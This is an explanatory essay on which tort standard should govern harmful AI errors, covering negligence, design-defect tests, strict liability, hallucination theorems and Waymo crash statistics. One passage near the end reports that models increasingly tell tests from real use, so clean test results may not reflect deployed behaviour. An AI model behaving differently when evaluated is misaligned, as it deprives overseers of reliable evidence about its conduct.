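# Which legal standard of defect should govern harmful errors by general-purpose AI

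## AI errors and the liability rules that could apply to them

General-purpose AI is software that can perform many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing computer code or operating other programs on a person's behalf. The best-known examples are chatbots and software agents that run on large language models. These systems make mistakes, some of which hurt people, and careful engineering reduces the number of mistakes but does not eliminate them. When an error injures someone, tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, largely determines who pays. Lawyers disagree about which tort rule fits. A court could ask whether the company that built the system was careless, whether the system itself was defective, or whether it behaved as a competent person would have. The court could also make the company pay regardless of whether it did anything wrong.

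### Where the errors come from and whom they reach

Developers train general-purpose AI systems rather than writing their answers or the rules for producing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with contributions from over 100 experts, developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data while a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections until its outputs improve. They then turn the resulting model into a usable system by adding a chat interface, filters, web access and other parts. Even the developer often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer or foresee which question will produce a bad one, and no known combination of methods makes these systems reliable enough for critical uses.

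New York City launched a chatbot, MyCity, to help residents start businesses. Some of its answers falsely stated that owners could legally take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) points out that nobody at City Hall had written code instructing the chatbot to give those answers.

Several parties may be involved when an AI system harms someone. The developer trains and releases the system. A deployer builds it into a service or uses it on others, as when a pharmacy chain puts another company's model behind its own help page. A user types the question. The victim may be that user or someone who never used the system, such as a child whose parent asked about a dose. Software agents add more steps between these parties and the harm. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar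 interviewed, describes an agent that splits one task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct what happened.

AI errors do not compare easily with broken parts. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) gives the classic example of a broken part, a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture that the other bottles on the shelf do not have. Everyone who uses the same version of an AI model uses the same network, so the copy that produced a dangerous answer is identical to the copies that produced good ones, and all of them have the same tendency to err. Yet nearly every use goes well, and the error appears only with certain questions or occasionally by chance, because chatbots usually select words partly at random.

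An AI error is not much like an ordinary design flaw. If a car's fuel tank is placed where a rear collision will rupture it, an engineer can identify the problem and move the tank, but nobody can locate the part of a neural network that holds one wrong answer about one drug. Bengio and colleagues also warn that agents built on the same base model may fail in the same way, though they found little evidence of this so far in deployed systems.

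### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer offers an assistant that answers questions about medicine doses. It answers 10 million questions a year, and 1 answer in 100,000, or 100 a year, is dangerously wrong. Most of these do no harm, because the user notices the mistake or asks a pharmacist. Ten lead to an injury, and each injury costs $1 million.

The developer could add a second AI model that checks every answer before the user sees it. The checker costs $4 million a year and prevents 6 of the 10 injuries.

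| Per year | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of the injuries | $10 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the checker | none | $4 million |
| Total cost | $10 million | $8 million |

The checker is worth having because it costs $4 million and prevents $6 million of harm. Suppose also that nobody knows of a further precaution worth its cost, so the last 4 injuries result from the residual error rate, the share of harmful errors that remains after every reasonable precaution. Human advisers, by comparison, give one dangerous answer in every 20,000, which would be 500 over 10 million questions, five times as many as the assistant.

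A liability rule affects both who bears the losses from the 4 injuries that the checker doesn't prevent and whether the developer installs the checker at all. A rule can handle one well and the other badly. If victims could never win in court, the developer would save $4 million a year by leaving the checker out, and all ten injured people would bear their own losses.

### What an injured person must prove

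The plaintiff, the person who sues, ordinarily has to prove four things. In an American civil case, that means showing that each is more likely true than not.

The defendant must have owed a legal duty to people in the plaintiff's position. American manufacturers once owed this duty only to those who had a contract with them, which for a car meant the dealer. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) removed that limit, and Sharkey notes that afterward a driver, or even a pedestrian hit by the car, could sue the manufacturer. The same change lets the user of a pharmacy's chatbot try to sue the developer behind it.

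The next element is breach or defect, which means that either the defendant took less care than the law required or the product was defective. Most of the dispute over AI errors is about this element, because the candidate rules differ mainly in what they require for it.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the breach or defect caused her injury. In the dosing example, she would have to show that the wrong answer hurt her, rather than her illness or her own mistake. If she claims that the developer should have included the checker, she must also show that it would have prevented her injury. The checker would have stopped 6 in 10 injuries, but perhaps no one can tell which ones. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, compares this problem to lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances, where courts already deal in probabilities, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's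 summary of an interview with him, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026).

Last, the plaintiff must have suffered a kind of damage that the law recognises. Bodily injury and property damage clearly qualify. Courts are more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss or for distress.

### The candidate rules

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts look at the developer's conduct, such as how it tested the system, what safeguards it added, and how it responded to reports of trouble. A developer that declined to spend $4 million to prevent $6 million of injuries looks careless, but one that installed the checker probably took reasonable care, so the 4 remaining victims would recover nothing from it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate rule for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate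 the risk to third parties.

Products liability makes sellers liable for harm caused by defective products, and American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from the intended design, such as a fracture in a bottle. The seller is liable for the resulting harm even if it took all reasonable care. According to Sharkey, courts justified this strict rule on the grounds that the manufacturer is in the best position to test the product and can spread the loss through insurance or a slightly higher price, while a consumer would struggle to prove what went wrong inside the factory. A related rule, the malfunction doctrine, lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the exact flaw.

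A design defect is a danger in a product's design, and therefore in every unit, that makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts have used two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test appeared in 1965 in the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential but non-binding summary of US common law. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a safer feasible alternative. Most courts now apply some version of the risk-utility test to designs. Sharkey describes it as "negligence-inflected" because weighing a design's good and bad features comes close to judging the designer's choices. Someone hurt by the assistant without its checker can cite the version with the checker as the safer alternative, but the 4 people hurt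 despite the checker have no such alternative.

The remaining kind of defect is a failure to warn users of risks that are not obvious. It costs a developer the least to fix, since the developer can add a line under each answer advising the user, for example, to confirm a dose with a pharmacist. It is unclear how many injuries such a warning prevents.

All of this assumes that AI is a product. Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, writes that under the majority rule, electronic data is not a product. Sharkey, however, would treat AI as a product because it can do harm on a large scale.

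A reasonable-machine benchmark would compare the AI's behaviour with that of a competent person or a comparable AI system. This would let a court judge what the system did without reconstructing how its makers trained it. The result depends heavily on what the court compares. The dosing assistant is five times safer than the human advisers on its yearly record. But the single answer that sent someone to hospital may well be one that no competent pharmacist would have given, and a pharmacist who gave it could not defend herself by citing thousands of correct answers to other people. If the court compares the assistant with other AI systems instead, its developer could pass by being no worse than its rivals, even if all of them left out a checker worth installing.

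Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Tort law already imposes it for manufacturing defects and for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which care cannot make safe. A broad version for AI would make the developer pay for every injury that its system's errors cause. The plaintiff would have to prove causation and damage, but not a defect. In the example, the developer would owe $10 million without the checker. With it, the developer would spend $4 million on the checker and $4 million on damages, saving $2 million overall, and the 4 remaining victims would receive compensation. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, favours the rule as a way to shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. The drawback is that developers also pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented, which may push them to charge more or to withdraw a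 service that is better than the human alternative.

With the invented figures, both negligence and strict liability give the developer a reason to install the checker, as long as injured people sue and courts get the facts right. The two rules treat the 4 injuries differently. It is harder to say whether people would sue and courts would get the facts right in cases involving real AI systems, because an outsider may not know that a checker existed, what it cost or how well it worked.

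### Who is choosing the rule

Courts choose which liability rules to apply case by case, mostly by extending existing ones. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. In England, an expert body called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce drafted a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI, including whether a person can be liable without fault, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

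Legislatures can replace the courts' choice with their own. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures enacted by American states in 2025, though many concern matters other than liability. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let a plaintiff sue a developer on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or strict liability for a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The bill's definition of "design" covers unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system, so on that wording a surprising answer would count as part of the design.

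Later proposals are narrower or still taking shape. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators were also discussing a bill that would override state AI laws and give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks, but no text was public as of September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and are preparing legislation that covers company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards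 and Liability*).

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, is working on the same problem more slowly. Its council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The institute usually restates the law that courts have made, but Geistfeld, who leads the drafting, said in the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that there were too few cases to restate. The project will instead produce "principles", which are recommendations that do not bind courts or legislatures. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School is now drafting alongside Geistfeld, and the participants listed on the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page include judges, academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The participants were still meeting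 to discuss drafts in June 2026.

The drafters seem somewhat wary of broad strict liability, judging by their papers, which The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises. One paper is a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for developing and releasing the large models that other products run on. Another argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out the extra cost of compensating victims through insurance. The institute has endorsed neither paper. Its project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it includes the overdose victims in the invented example but not a New York shopkeeper who lost money by following MyCity's legal advice.

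## Why some errors remain, and how error rates are measured

The dosing example assumed that four people a year would still be hurt after the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost. Mathematics and error counts can each help show whether real systems have such a minimum level of harm, and how high it is. The mathematics concerns hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements that a language model produces.

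### What the theorems prove

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), which produces a base model, and then turn the base model into an assistant (post-training). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model that predicts text well should be expected to produce some falsehoods, even if every document it learned from is true.

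Their proof relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear in ordinary text about that often. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically off could predict better by correcting them.

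The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, and on which day. Such sentences are common, so a good predictor has to treat them as likely, but almost every one that the model makes up will be false. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules.

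The minimum hallucination rate depends on how many arbitrary facts the training data leave out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the next facts drawn will be new. A calibrated model makes claims of this unseen kind about as often as they occur in real text, and it has no way to get them right. A model's hallucination rate is therefore at least the share of facts seen once, minus its miscalibration and some correction terms that are usually small.

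The bound depends on assumptions about the unseen facts. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough, and the version without this limit needs a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. The paper also derives new lower bounds to complement the original ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to errors of any kind by linking the writing of false statements to the failure to recognise them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half of them errors picked at random, and the task of sorting one half from the other. Any language model can do the sorting: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, which the proof sets at one divided by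 the number of possible errors. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration.

If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects true statements, their probabilities are below the threshold. A calibrated model still gives the statements below the threshold the right total probability, and nearly all of them are false, so the model writes false statements in place of the true ones the sorter rejected. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up only half of the pile.

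Birthdays are a convenient example because each person has 1 right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them, or 20%, concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. For a perfectly calibrated base model, the theorem subtracts from that 20% about 0.5 percentage points for the small number of possible wrong dates and about 1.5 points for sampling error. If people ask about the same mix of people that the training data cover, at least 18% of the model's responses to birthday questions will then be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly 20%, which is close to this minimum. With only 10,000 birthday statements, the sampling correction would exceed 20 percentage points, and the theorem would not establish any minimum error rate above zero.

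OpenAI employs three of the 2025 paper's four authors and has an obvious interest in how courts think about hallucinations. But the result is a proof that others can check, and the paper's later arguments are not especially convenient for developers.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala write that their bound should not be taken to mean hallucinations are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system answers very few questions, and the theorem does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

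Commercial assistants fall between the base model and the database. Post-training makes them less calibrated, as OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed, but it can also teach them to admit uncertainty. Assistants still answer when they should not, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so answering can raise a model's score but never lower it.

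They propose stating a confidence target in the question and penalising mistakes accordingly. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9. If a model has 80% confidence in its answer, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so declining scores better. Under the usual scoring, the expected score for the same answer is 0.8.

The developer or deployer of a commercial product has to choose the target. Suppose the dosing assistant, before its developer adds the checker, declines the 1% of questions on which it is least certain, including half of those it would have answered dangerously. It would turn away 100,000 people a year and avoid 50 dangerous answers, or one for every 2,000 refusals. If everyone it turned away asked a human adviser instead, those advisers would give about 5 dangerous answers at their usual rate. These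 figures are invented, but it is realistic to suppose that refusals would catch more than their share of errors. Both papers cite research showing that a model's probabilities and internal activity carry signals of when it is wrong. Part of the error rate therefore depends on how many questions the developer or deployer is willing to leave unanswered.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

A developer that calls an error inevitable may mean that some error was bound to occur, that its error rate could not have been lower, or that nobody could have prevented this particular error. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

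Any system that answers a broad range of questions can safely be expected to make some errors. But a single wrong answer in 10 million would make that claim true, so it does not help a court tell a careful developer from a careless one.

The theorems set a minimum error rate for calibrated base models, not for the assistants that companies sell, so they do not show that an assistant's error rate could not have been lower. An assistant can avoid some errors by declining to answer or by looking facts up in a database, and Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports the second approach. Sometimes a better model is enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that works through intermediate steps, spells the word out and reliably counts one. A lawyer who defended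 V3's mistake as statistically inevitable would therefore have been wrong. The theorems do not address whether an available improvement was worth its cost.

A claim that a particular error was unpreventable needs evidence about that error. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. The same is probably true of the standard dose of a common drug. A model that gets it wrong has failed for some other reason, such as limited capacity, mistakes in the documents, or an unusually phrased question, and a lookup might have caught the error. A developer may also have been able to lower the error rate, as with the checker in the dosing example, without being able to predict which errors would disappear.

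### What tests of current models measure

To apply a standard of defect, a court would want to know how often a system gives harmful answers in ordinary use, but most tests of language models measure something else. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and none got both the title and the year right. These trials are too few to give an error rate, and they were run in 2025 on models without web search that have since been replaced by newer ones.

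Larger tests give an error rate, but it depends on the questions and on how the scoring treats refusals. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly and 20 wrongly, while another answers 75 correctly and 5 wrongly and declines the remaining 20. The first model scores higher on accuracy but gives four times as many wrong answers. A model's score on one set of questions also does not reliably predict its score on another. Bengio and colleagues described the performance of leading systems in February 2026 as "jagged", with expert-level answers in science alongside failures at counting the objects in a picture.

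Even a low rate of harmful errors matters because so many people use AI systems. According to the same report, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each asked one question a week, a harmful error rate of one in a million would mean 700 harmful errors a week, yet a test of a few thousand questions would most likely find no such errors.

### Counting crashes per mile

Self-driving cars provide a much better count. American regulators require the companies that run them to report crashes, and Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. Researchers can divide the harm from reported crashes by those miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers. Geistfeld has proposed using such fleet data as a legal test.

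Waymo's researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published the early comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), summarises their results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. In the 56.7-million-mile study, they split the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo now updates the figures on its website, most recently through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted third-party liability claims instead of crashes. In the main outside check, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

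| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| | | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% (95% interval: 60% to 75%) |
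| | | Injury crashes | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |

The four comparisons are not independent, because the later totals include the earlier miles and all the mileage figures come from Waymo. Still, they use different records of harm, and all show large reductions. The 95% figure is based on only about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Assuming the human rate is exact, a standard calculation for counts of that size puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%.

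Human drivers fail to report many crashes, whereas Waymo had to report even light contact. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have reported, or possibly would have reported, 22% of them. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, and they counted the doubtful cases as reportable, which raises the cars' crash rate.

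The choice of human baseline has attracted more criticism. Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting on the institute's study, called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues say more mildly that the average human record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car safe. Swiss Re partly met the objection by adding a second baseline of people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. Against those drivers, the reductions were 86% for property-damage claims and 90% for bodily-injury claims, hardly smaller than against the first baseline. A baseline of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

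About half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's comparison involved a car with nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. That seems to answer most of the objection. Quartz (2026) reports a further concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Results also vary by city and by company. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 3% above the human one in Austin, where they had very little data. They recorded three Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether the cars did better or worse than human drivers, although Waymo's larger count now shows an 86% reduction in cyclist injuries. An earlier San Francisco comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*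 (2024), put Waymo's crash rate below that of human ride-hail drivers and put Cruise, then a competitor, well above the human rate. Waymo's figures are therefore not evidence about self-driving cars in general.

All of these crash counts include crashes that someone else caused. Of the 64 crashes, Teoh and colleagues thought a Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 and possibly in another 5. A lawsuit over one crash would depend on whether the car was the main contributor, which cannot be determined from the fleet average.

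### The rule of three

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may drive for years without one, and a clean record still leaves room for a real risk. The rule of three measures how much room. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failure, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

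(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. They calculated that this would take 100 test cars, driving day and night, about 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate was about the same as the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

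Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, including about 50 million in the previous three months. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July. Those 275 million miles meet the requirement only if they include no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human baseline. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, a rate that counts vehicles rather than deaths. About 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a rate below that. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but by the rule of three, their true rate could be up to 6 per 100 million, nearly three times the human rate. In March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles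 but still did not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, saying it had too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but makes this assumption explicit, in a system safety mailing list quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo updates its software and enters new cities, and its totals combine all versions. The early miles are evidence about the current cars only if the updates have not introduced new faults.

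### Why chatbots have no equivalent of the mile

A general-purpose system lacks a good denominator for its error rate. Miles driven differ in difficulty, but researchers can adjust for the city and the type of road. A chatbot's answers range from recipes to advice on overdoses, and researchers have no similar way to make them comparable. If users asked for many more recipes on top of their other questions, harmful errors per answer would fall without making anyone safer. For a software agent, it is not even clear whether to count instructions, steps or finished tasks.

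There is also no reliable count of the harmful errors themselves. A Waymo car's sensors register a collision, and the company must report it. Someone who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice does so at home, perhaps days later, and may never connect the illness with the answer. There is also little to compare a chatbot's errors with, because wrong advice from a relative or a website seldom leaves a record. Even for cars, a crash count is hard to use without the number of miles driven. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Kalra, 2017), which was testimony to Congress, discusses a federal finding that Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system had 40% fewer airbag crashes than earlier Teslas. The regulator had not said how many miles each group had driven, so nobody could tell whether the difference was meaningful.

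A narrow use is easier to measure. The developer of the dosing assistant could draw questions at random from real use and have pharmacists check the answers. To show that the assistant errs less often than human advisers, who give one dangerous answer in 20,000, the developer would need 60,000 checked answers, none of them dangerous. Even an assistant whose true rate was 1 in 100,000 would have a 45% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer and failing the test. A pass would cover only dosing questions from the period sampled.

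Errors that all copies of a model share cause a deeper problem, because the rule of three treats every trial as separate evidence. Suppose that a manufacturer doubles the strength of a common medicine, and the assistant goes on giving the old number of tablets. Only some human pharmacists would miss the notice, but every copy of the assistant would make the same mistake from the same day. The 10 million good answers of the year before would be no evidence about this risk, because none of them came after such a change. For failures of this kind, the year is closer to one trial than to 10 million. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far of agents failing together, but they could not have expected to find much in a short record.

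The bound is nearly useless with so few trials. If each year counts as one trial, then after three years without a shared failure, the annual chance of one could still be as high as 63%. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without a shared failure, and the system and its uses would have to stay the same throughout.

Rare catastrophes also pose this problem, and their losses are much larger. A single $10 billion failure would cost as much as 2,500 years of the injuries that remain after the developer installs the checker. Even a carefully measured ordinary error rate could look excellent until the day of that failure. Testing before release helps only partly. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. When a model can make that distinction, a clean test result may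 not reflect how it behaves in real use. For cars, Kalra expected widespread use to readily supply the proof of safety that testing could not. Waiting for such evidence about catastrophic failures carries the risk that the first informative event will be a catastrophe.

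## How design-defect tests treat a statistically inevitable error

A court hearing a claim over a wrong dose has to decide, on the evidence available, whether the assistant was defective. The tests for a design defect lead to different answers, especially for the 4 people a year who are still hurt after the developer installs the checker. These tests apply only if the assistant counts as a product, which American courts have not settled.

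### What an ordinary user expects

The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A of the Second Restatement. Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* traces it to judges who thought injured people should not have to prove what had gone wrong inside a company. Many of the leading cases then concerned manufacturing defects, which probably influenced the drafters, and section 402A gives little guidance about a danger that every unit shares. Almost every state still adopted section 402A within a few years.

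Under the official comments on section 402A, good whiskey is not defective merely because it makes people drunk, since everyone knows that it does, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is defective. A developer could argue that a chatbot's mistakes are like drunkenness, a danger the public already understands. But people can know that chatbots make mistakes without expecting a particular mistake. Someone who would shrug at a wrong birthday may be astonished when a chatbot states ten times the right dose of a child's painkiller, particularly if it was sold to answer questions about doses. The developer's argument would also reduce the test's protection as people got used to errors, so an industry with a bad reputation would face less liability than one with a good reputation.

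Another comment covers useful products that nobody can make completely safe. Its example is the rabies vaccine, which sometimes had serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and warns of the danger. Residual errors look similar to those side effects, but courts have mostly reserved this exception for drugs and other medical products. The exception also would not help a developer that left out the checker, because that developer could have made its assistant safer.

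California has worked out the limits of the consumer-expectations test in the most detail. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a worker hurt while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground sued its manufacturer. The state's supreme court let plaintiffs prove a design defect in either of two ways: by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a wheel of a driver's Camaro came loose in a collision and crushed the floor beneath her feet, breaking her ankles. The court restricted the consumer-expectations test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe the product should be. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but they do not know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular kind of crash, so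 deciding that requires expert testimony and a weighing of risks and benefits.

A tenfold overdose resembles the explosion at the stoplight, because a juror can compare the answer with the instructions on the package. A subtle interaction between two drugs is more like the wheel assembly. Even for the overdose, jurors do not know from everyday experience how low a language model's error rate can be made. If users expect every answer about a dose to be safe, all 4 people hurt despite the checker should win. If users expect only that the assistant will seldom hurt anyone, one injury in 2.5 million answers probably meets that expectation, and all 4 should lose. The test gives no clear way to choose between these expectations.

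According to Clune, about half the states have abandoned or restricted the test, often because judges find it vague or doubt that juries can assess complex designs. She replies that jurors can weigh expert evidence and that courts have made the test more rigorous, in some states by adding risk-utility factors. She mainly argues that plaintiffs need a claim that does not depend on evidence the manufacturer holds. This argument is especially strong for AI, because the developer has the model, the test results and often the only record of what the system wrote.

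Under a comment on section 402A, a seller may assume that users will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when they do so is not defective. A one-line warning to confirm every dose with a pharmacist could therefore make a dosing assistant non-defective, because no wrong answer would hurt anyone if every user followed it. But people use a dosing assistant largely to avoid asking a pharmacist. The Third Restatement takes the opposite position, that a warning does not replace a reasonable safer design. Even under the older rule, a user told only that "AI can make mistakes" does not learn how frequent or serious the mistakes are, and she can still reasonably expect the assistant not to recommend a lethal dose of a common drug.

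### Weighing the cost of the checker

The Third Restatement, published in 1998, dropped consumer expectations as a separate test for designs. Under its section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff has to prove that the alternative existed, a requirement Clune describes as controversial.

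The assistant without its checker fails this test, since a $4 million checker would have prevented $6 million of harm. This result depends on comparing the assistant with the same assistant plus the checker. Clune notes that when courts first began to weigh risks against benefits, some considered the whole product and others only the missing safety feature. Suppose that users would otherwise ask human advisers, whose wrong answers lead to injury as often as the assistant's do. The advisers' 500 dangerous answers would cause 50 injuries, compared with 10 from the assistant without the checker. A court that considers the whole product would see $40 million of harm avoided and might approve the design. A court that considers only the missing feature would see a net loss of $2 million from leaving it out. Section 2(b) leads to the second comparison, which is clearly better for encouraging precautions.

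The need to prove causation can distort the result. If nobody can tell which 6 injuries the checker would have prevented, each of the ten victims can show a 60% chance that it would have prevented hers. That meets the more-likely-than-not standard, so all ten might recover, although some courts distrust proof based on statistics alone. A different safeguard might cost $2 million and prevent 4 of the 10 injuries. It would also be worth having, but each victim could show only a 40% chance that it would have helped. All ten might lose, and the developer would save $2 million by omitting it.

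Once the checker is in place, the remaining 4 victims need another alternative. One of them might propose a second checker that costs $5 million a year and prevents 2 more injuries. A court would reject it because it costs $3 million more than the harm it prevents, so the 4 victims would bear their own losses.

California makes it easier for plaintiffs to bring such a claim. Under the risk-benefit part of *Barker*, the plaintiff must show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer of the dosing assistant could probably do this with the pharmacists' checks and the comparison with human advisers. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would find it much harder, because nobody has a reliable count of the chatbot's harmful errors. If neither side can show whether a safer design was worthwhile, the developer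 loses in California, although it would win under section 2(b).

### What counts as an alternative design

A trained model has no part that an engineer could move, like a fuel tank, so the plaintiff must identify something else the developer could have done, such as adding a filter, training the model differently, keeping an older model in service or making the system decline the question.

A filter, such as the checker, is the easiest to prove because it is a separate component with its own price. Lawyers can also put the same question to the assistant a thousand times with the filter and a thousand times without it, and count the dangerous answers, a kind of test that is impossible after a car crash. They need the exact question and model version to do this, so a developer that deletes old versions and records destroys some of the best evidence for either side.

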